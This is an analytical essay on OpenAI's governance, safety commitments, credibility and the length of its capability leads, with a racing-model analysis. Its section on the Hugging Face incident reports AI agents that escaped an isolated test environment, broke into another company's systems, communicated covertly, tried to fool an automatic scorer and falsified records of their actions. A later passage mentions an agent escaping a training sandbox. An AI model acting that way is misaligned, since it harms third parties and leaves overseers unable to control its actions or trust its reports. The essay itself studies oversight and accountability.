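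The most concrete result concerns OpenAI's structure. In April 2025, former employees and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to become a for-profit business (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). Two weeks later, after discussions with both officials, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The letter was not the only pressure on the officials, but writing to them got its signatories more from OpenAI than most seem to have achieved as employees.

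A defender of the Charter can count these former safety staff as a success, because their work at the frontier made them credible and there would be fewer of them without OpenAI. However, they needed only a few years there, and their experience would have remained useful even if OpenAI had fallen behind. They also can't replace the colleagues who stayed, since an outsider can't delay a launch.

### What the numbers would show

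The most useful figure would be the share of OpenAI's safety researchers who stay for at least two years, compared with the same share for its other researchers of similar seniority and for safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Similar shares would suggest ordinary turnover. If OpenAI's safety researchers left much faster than its other researchers, the cause would probably be something about safety work there. Yearly counts of safety staff, under one fixed definition, would show whether hiring had replaced the people who left.

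OpenAI does not publish either figure. The only count of safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the group working on AGI safety had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16 that year. If a quarter of employees left every year, which would be high for most companies, a group of 30 would lose about five people in eight months, not about 14. But Kokotajlo was estimating after he had left OpenAI, and some of the people who left the group may have moved to other work inside the company. He blamed the decline on a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk and the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff.

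Retention figures exist only for whole companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic and 78 percent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI evidently had more trouble keeping staff in general, so some of its safety staff probably left for reasons unrelated to safety.

Even good staffing figures would not show how much authority safety staff have. A team of ten that can change a launch gives the company more control over its models than a team of 200 that never does. It would help to know how often safety staff asked to delay a launch, how often the company agreed, and what happened to the people who asked. OpenAI could publish the first two figures without revealing anything about how it builds its models.

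## OpenAI's commitments and its credibility

If OpenAI published how often its safety staff asked for delays, outsiders would still have to decide whether to believe the figures. A company's credibility is other people's willingness to act on its word. OpenAI needs little credibility to influence others through a training method or a set of tests, which anyone can use without trusting the company. It needs more to influence rivals by example, because they can't see whether it follows its own rules when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It needs the most when it proposes shared limits, since a developer that slows down because OpenAI promised to do the same will lose ground if OpenAI doesn't.

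### The promise to stop competing

The boldest commitment in OpenAI's Charter is the stop-and-assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The company left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

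OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough, how likely it was to succeed and whether it was ahead. The clause suits a race with a clear front-runner. When OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, as they were in November 2026, OpenAI can reasonably say that nobody is about to get there first.

The clause nearly disappeared in the restructuring. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, did not mention it, and it survived because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on keeping the whole Charter, according to Not For Private Gain. Six months later Altman left it out of his new principles. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe any preparations for keeping it. The clause could make a race safer if a careful competitor felt able to pause for tests, expecting OpenAI to help rather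 than overtake it, but no competitor could sensibly rely on that now.

Under a related safeguard dating from 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI, which left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concluded that this safeguard appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles.

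### The board's power

OpenAI's nonprofit board originally controlled the company and owed its first duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors used that power to dismiss Altman. They said little publicly about their reasons, and a staff revolt soon brought him back.

In March 2024 a law firm that OpenAI had hired to review the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, said that he had repeatedly withheld information and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. But it showed that the directors could not remove the chief executive against his employees' wishes, although OpenAI's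 structure gave them the right to.

The 2025 agreements gave the nonprofit a narrower but more firmly worded power. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the California Attorney General's terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called nonprofit control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter later testified that the committee had twice formally asked for delays, which partly answers Weissman's objection.

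But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee of part-time directors has its own staff. If the committee relies on the company for information, it can block only the dangers the company tells it about.

### The exit agreements

When the news site Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares from staff who criticized the company. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. He may have signed them without noticing what they allowed. OpenAI dropped the policy, released most former staff from the agreements and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

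The quick reversal was to OpenAI's credit, but the documents made Altman's account of his own knowledge harder to accept.

### Restructuring and the word "safely"

The attorneys general restored some, but not all, of the commitments that OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| Commitment | Before the restructuring | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
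|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept with the Charter |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | Removed |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

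The first row matters because directors of a public benefit corporation may lawfully choose profit over purpose, as Dorff and Whitmer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*. They wanted the mission to have absolute priority, which the attorneys general secured for safety and security but not for other decisions, such as lobbying. The last row creates a new conflict because the nonprofit gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the people responsible for caution a reason to favor speed.

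A change to OpenAI's mission statement attracted more attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the statement in its tax filing for 2024. She wrote that every earlier filing contained the word, but the texts she reprinted include it only for 2022 and 2023, while earlier ones referred to "safe" AI. The new mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, comes from the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI was partly bringing its tax form into line with what it already said elsewhere.

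Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, fears that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if it isn't in the mission. His concern is fair, although a mission to benefit humanity with AGI still implies making it safe. The same filing dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase in every version since 2016. That deletion is more revealing about the company, but OpenAI had in practice already given up this freedom in 2019 by creating its commercial arm.

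### The defense contract

OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024, so the ban was no longer in force when it signed its agreement with the Department of War in February 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed such bans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI's Charter still commits it to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", but whether the contract conflicts with that commitment depends on its terms and on what the military does with the models. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether the safety committee reviewed the contract.

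The timing did more damage than the contract itself, because Anthropic had just refused to lift its safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Desmarais reported that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favor of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI may have negotiated protections of its own, but a rival that refuses a powerful customer on safety grounds would now hesitate to count on OpenAI's support.

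### What the Musk trial settled

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). He also wanted Altman removed. After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and on 18 May 2026 the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

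The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI never considered whether the company's founders had misused donations or broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Neither OpenAI nor its critics can therefore cite the verdict as a finding on whether the company kept its word.

Much of the testimony at the trial concerned Altman's integrity, and court papers revealed that he held more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to look into his dealings. But OpenAI kept its structure, and the company, valued at $852 billion, remained on track for a huge stock market listing (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

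### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents got out of an environment designed to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary. It did not say that the agents had been cooperating or that staff had seen warning signs. Within days, AI executives were demanding more detail, and Brockman avoided journalists' questions while promising that the company was investigating (Fortune (2026)).

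OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It disclosed that an internal team had noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May. The people who responded to a related outage in July did not understand what that meant. OpenAI said that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Not For Private Gain drew attention to OpenAI's disclosure that on 27 June responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

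METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions.

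OpenAI gave the investigators good access to the agents' behavior. Three people spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI twice invited them back, once to supply a more complete set of transcripts after they noted gaps. It paid no fee but provided about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR reported that the company had withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting choices.

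The bigger limitation was the inquiry's scope. OpenAI confined it to 26 June through 13 July, and METR looked almost entirely at the last week of that period. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Outsiders therefore confirmed what the agents did but not what OpenAI's managers knew or how they responded, which matters most for the company's credibility.

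OpenAI then changed its rules to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest planned training run remained on hold, but two days later, according to Not For Private Gain, it had restarted the run.

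Members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), and California's attorney general began investigating. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organizations' systems. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The three researchers had feared that the October dismissals would end METR's work at OpenAI, but so far they have not.

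### Grades and polls

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The grades were based on evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 4.3) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
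| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |

OpenAI came second of the nine companies, and the reviewers put it first in risk assessment for its broad testing. Its overall grade fell from the previous winter's C+, but the drop means little because OpenAI missed another C+ by only 0.02 points. The gap with Anthropic in governance is more informative. The institute wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the internal Safety Advisory Group and to bring its lobbying into line with its safety commitments.

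The institute is not neutral, since it campaigned for the proposed 2023 pause, and its indicators include whether companies answered its own survey. It found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in a poll of the general public on the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America. The Harris Poll surveyed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March, mostly before the defense contract, and asked each to rate two companies they knew. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of one point in 2024.

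*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses daily surveys by the polling firm Morning Consult, which ask whether people trust a brand to do the right thing. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Americans' net trust in OpenAI (the share who trusted it minus the share who distrusted it) fell by 2.2 points. Anthropic gained 1.4 points and Google's Gemini gained 6, while Meta AI lost 5. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust, so OpenAI's decline was ordinary for the industry. About three quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, so its better figures come from a smaller and probably better-informed group.

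### Changing position in the open

OpenAI has a defense for some of its reversals. Altman made "adaptability" one of the company's five principles of 2026, arguing that a company facing an unpredictable future has to update its positions as it learns. He is right about forecasts and policies. OpenAI would not deserve more trust if it had kept its 2019 rules for GPT-2 out of pride. Safety advocates also wanted one of its later changes, its support for mandatory audits.

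The argument is weaker for promises meant to bind a company when keeping them becomes inconvenient. The stop-and-assist promise, which Altman left out without explanation, would be hardest for OpenAI to keep if a rival were about to win, when its leaders would have the strongest reasons to reconsider.

OpenAI's lapse over its Preparedness Framework was less deliberate. OpenAI said it would review the framework at least once a year and update it before any model reached the Critical level. By September the framework was 17 months old, and OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity without yet publishing the update, as Not For Private Gain noted. OpenAI did add strict safeguards, but it had to devise them under pressure.

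OpenAI has kept other commitments, some to its own disadvantage. About six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, the co-inventor of its human feedback method, as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. In mid-September Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Within two weeks the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its August account of the Hugging Face incident gave regulators and critics much of the evidence they have since used against it.

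### Has OpenAI lost influence?

The signs that are easy to count show no loss of credibility for OpenAI. Stanciuc reported on Altman's address to the UN Security Council only two months after the incident became public. Hugging Face itself worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined its program for trusted defenders. YouGov (2026) found that 33.7 percent of Americans who had recently used generative AI preferred ChatGPT, compared with 18.2 percent for Gemini.

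But people can use a product, invest in its maker or invite its chief executive to speak without believing his promises. A better measure would compare how often rivals voluntarily adopted OpenAI's safety proposals before and after the November 2023 board crisis, and how often they adopted Anthropic's. There are too few cases for a meaningful count. The clearest ones, staged release and the 2022 deployment guidelines, predate the crisis. But OpenAI's rivals have grown much stronger since then, so they would have had less reason to follow it even if it had kept every promise.

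Officials and other companies now ask OpenAI for more proof, but they ask Anthropic for more too. Distrust of the whole industry explains this at least as well as anything OpenAI did.

The proposal of 30 November will be a harder test of OpenAI's credibility than any invitation to speak, because competitors would have to accept limits on their most valuable work. They would need either to trust OpenAI or to be able to check that it complies. OpenAI could make checking easier by letting inspectors examine its training runs before any rival agrees to do the same.

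## How long OpenAI's leads have lasted

Rivals have little reason to accept OpenAI's terms if they expect to catch up within weeks. The Charter's case for being at the frontier therefore depends partly on how long a position there lasts, which varies with the measure used.

### Three ways to measure a lead

The simplest way to measure a lead is to count the days from when OpenAI releases a model until a rival releases one about as good. Anyone can check the dates, but whether the rival's model is about as good depends on the task. A rival may match OpenAI's model at mathematics in January but not at programming until June.

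Epoch AI's Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before models get nearly everything right, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common. Epoch AI links them through the models in between, which were tested on some of the older benchmarks and some of the newer ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Dividing the gap between two scores by the number of points the best models usually gain in a year gives the gap in years.

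Both methods cover only released models. The companies also have stronger unreleased models, and the gap between those is the most accurate measure of who is ahead, but outsiders cannot see it.

### The record since GPT-4

GPT-4 had the longest lead. By Epoch's count, it topped the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024. The end date comes from the version name of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released on 4 March. Google had opened Gemini Ultra to the public in early February and said it beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Whether the lead ended with Gemini Ultra or Claude 3 Opus, it lasted about a year.

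The length of OpenAI's lead with o1 depends on the measure. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, so by that standard the lead lasted about four months. But R1 was weaker over a wider range of tests, and OpenAI stayed at the top of the index until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI did, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

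Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4's release and June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. This median understates how long companies led, because a company often overtook its own model. For example, GPT-5 led for 61 days before OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which passed it. OpenAI's leads are longer when its consecutive leading models are combined, using Epoch's scores and release dates.

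| OpenAI models at the top | From | Overtaken or matched by | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| o1-mini, then o1 | 12 September 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 194 days |
| o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 10 June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro through GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Fable 5 (about level) | 180 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 days |

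By this count, OpenAI's leads still lasted five or six months until the middle of 2026. But Epoch counts any higher score as a lead, so some of these leads were very small. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was only 0.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interrupts OpenAI's lead for two weeks in the scores Epoch published in May, but not in those it published soon afterwards.

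The same thing happened at the end of that run. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. A recalculation then put GPT-5.5 Pro back ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch's range of uncertainty for each model is more than ten points wide, so these scores can't show which was better.

### Five points in eight days

A larger gap opened in November. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, at 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap was equivalent to a little over four months of progress. By 17 November, eight days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

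The two figures measure different things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level). Converting points into months at the average rate gives something like the backward-looking gap, but it cannot predict when a particular rival will release its next model.

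A company's score rises only when it releases something, so OpenAI's 169 on 9 November also did not reflect the work it had done on its models since GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the date given in Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI gained its five points over 75 days, 67 of which had passed before Fable 5.2 appeared.

At the old rate, five points would have taken about 130 days. Of the 122-day difference between that and eight days, 67 days were work that outsiders could not see, and OpenAI saved the other 55 by improving faster than the old trend. Its pace between the two releases was equivalent to about 24 points a year. The split is approximate because it comes from a single pair of models with uncertain scores. Still, someone who consulted the index would have credited Anthropic with a four-month lead on 16 November and no lead two days later.

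Other measures did not show the two models tied. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

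OpenAI's previous model had a similar weakness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra's overall score as 166, three points lower than Epoch did in November. A developer can lead in one field while trailing in another, and it is hard to see what an overall lead of two or three points would mean to a rival or a government. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

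### Models the companies have not released

In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored five points higher than Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best public model. But Anthropic already had Mythos, which it had not released. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos released in June, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 Pro. If Mythos was that capable in April, OpenAI's clearest lead of the year over Anthropic was only over Anthropic's public models.

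The ranking can also understate OpenAI's position, because a developer that holds a model back for safety looks slower than it is. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the model's capabilities never counted toward the company's score.

Outsiders occasionally learn what unreleased models can do. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes how a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. OpenAI's long-running internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture that spring. These results are a poor guide to which company is ahead, because companies publicize their successes and the two models worked on different problems. METR has tested several companies' internal models and is better placed than anyone else to compare them, but it needs the companies' permission to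 publish non-public evidence.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A lead over other large companies is different from a lead over everyone. A few companies can control who has a capability only until an open-weight model has it too, because anyone with enough hardware can remove that model's safeguards.

Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in a similar study covering January 2023 to October 2025. The average gap was 8 points.

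At 14 points a year, 8 points would be a lag of nearly seven months, not four. Much of the difference comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up, which lets an open model score somewhat lower if the shortfall could be due to chance. If the open model must score higher, the lag rises to six months. Even that may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers could not have prepared for.

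Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking, where a lead matters most to defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study that put the lag at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

People disagree about whether open models are catching up. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was shrinking drastically. That is true over a longer period. SemiAnalysis estimates that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, until July 2024, but matched GPT-4o in about seven months. Epoch's figures for 2026, however, suggest that the gap has widened slightly.

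### Did OpenAI shorten its own leads?

Any company that releases a model helps its competitors somewhat. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that it is possible, so they work on repeating it. Several laboratories repeated the breakthrough behind OpenAI's o1 within months of its release.

Rivals can also train their models on a stronger model's answers. Fast Company Middle East reported that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, and that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts for the same purpose. Epoch AI guesses that this lets a developer use several times less computing power, which helps it follow the leader but probably not overtake a leader that has ten times as much.

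OpenAI could have avoided these effects only by keeping its models private, which would have meant giving up its revenue and its strategy of iterative deployment. Former OpenAI staff at Anthropic also shortened the company's lead when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had been the top model for a year.

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Two days later Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. In April Alphabet merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined group later produced Gemini.

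Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, and put a chatbot into its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. OpenAI's competitors also attracted investment. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June, and that autumn Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google promised it up to $2 billion. Five months after Amazon's announcement, Anthropic had a model that overtook GPT-4.

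Several of OpenAI's competitors were already developing or funding advanced AI before ChatGPT came out, so this sequence doesn't show that OpenAI prompted them to start. In April 2022, Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Anthropic raised $580 million that month, and later wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 months before anyone outside the company used ChatGPT.

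ChatGPT most clearly affected what companies were willing to release. Google and Anthropic had both withheld strong chatbots from the public, and both had released one by the end of March 2023. ChatGPT's effect on the speed of research is much less certain, and guesses in the dispute over RLHF ranged from one to 16 weeks.

The effect on OpenAI's own lead is even less certain, because ChatGPT also helped OpenAI by bringing it Microsoft's money, many users and a better chance of hiring good researchers. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, when Google was already hurrying, and still had the longest lead on record. It might have led for two years if Google had not hurried, or Google might have reached the same level on its original schedule.

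Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. That fits the view that a steady build-up was under way, but the series starts after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT changed the trend. Testing that would require a series that begins several years earlier and separates spending on language models from the rest. It would also have to allow for the year or more that a data center takes to build, since decisions made in early 2023 would mostly show up in 2024.

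The best evidence on whether ChatGPT shortened OpenAI's lead would be Google's internal plans from before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. If Google had already approved the computing power for a model like Gemini and scheduled a chatbot for 2023, ChatGPT changed little except the order of release. If Google approved them only after the code red, ChatGPT probably did shorten the lead. Anthropic's fundraising records could similarly show whether ChatGPT helped it raise money, by comparing what the same investors offered before the launch and a few months later.

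## What a short lead allows a company to do

The length of OpenAI's lead limits how much extra safety work it can do before a rival passes it. Suppose a company is L months ahead of its nearest rival, and safety work delays its next release by d months. If the rival carries on as before, the company's lead shrinks to L − d months, so it stays ahead only if d is less than L. The delay also keeps the new capability unavailable for d months or until the rival releases its own version, whichever comes first.

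Six weeks is a realistic value for d, since Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least that long in November 2026.

| Lead before the delay | Position after a six-week delay | How much later the capability reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 46 weeks ahead | Six weeks |
| Four months | About 11 weeks ahead | Six weeks |
| One week | Five weeks behind | One week |

GPT-4 had a lead of about a year. Claude Fable 5.2 appeared to have a lead of about four months, but OpenAI caught up in eight days. A company with a one-week lead can still spend six weeks making its own model safer, but the public gets the same capability from its rival after a week.

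A company can fall five weeks behind and still be at the frontier. If officials, customers and researchers treat a company as a frontier developer when its best model is up to F months behind, a company with a lead of L stays at the frontier as long as its total delay, d, is less than L + F. If F is four months and the lead is one week, it can delay for about 18 weeks in total, or three delays of six weeks, even if its rivals never slow down. The Charter requires only that OpenAI be on the cutting edge, so OpenAI can be much more cautious than the length of its leads suggests. It would lose the power to decide when a capability becomes available if it fell behind, but a company with a lead of one week has very little of that power anyway.

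This arithmetic assumes that the company knows its lead, L, which it can't, because its rivals have unreleased models. A company that thinks it is four months ahead may be level with them. A week of delay also means losing more progress as AI speeds up research. At the old trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-week delay loses 1.6 points, but at OpenAI's pace between its two autumn releases it loses 2.8.

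### A model of racing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to model how careful teams would choose to be in a race to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's speed is its skill minus s, and the fastest team builds the AI first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

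A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the second team can overtake by choosing a level just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, when s > Δ/e. In this model, the leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, in proportion to its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

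Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it has to give up to win. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster in the same example falls to one half with two teams and four fifths with five. The difference is larger when skill matters more. If μ is 2, two teams without this information take full precautions, while two fully informed teams run a 42 percent risk of disaster.

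The model leaves out much of what happened in 2026. It assumes one race with one winner, while real companies overtake each other several times a year and none has won outright. Its teams can't make agreements, inspect each other or answer to a government. It treats safety purely as a disadvantage, although customers preferred AI models trained with human feedback. It also includes enmity between companies, which nobody can measure.

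Under the formula Δ/e, where Δ is a company's lead and e is how much its rivals mind losing to it, a company with a small lead can still be careful if e is low. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause would have worked this way, since a rival willing to help the winner has an e close to 0.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin connects the pause in training and testing that OpenAI dates to September with an agent's escape from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. OpenAI called the competitive loss "real", but outsiders can't measure it. GPT-6 Astra still led Epoch's index until November, so the pause did not immediately push OpenAI out of first place. Five days after Astra's release,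 the company revealed that a stronger unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's loss from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a little easier to estimate. Without that model, OpenAI's newest was its September release, and the company spent about eight days in second place behind Fable 5.2. Even this may overstate the loss, because GPT-6.1 might not have been good enough to stay ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI may also have lost sales.

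There is no clear sign that rivals followed either step. Anthropic released a stronger model in November. Dario Amodei published an essay in September calling for everyone to slow down, but that is different from matching a competitor's pause.

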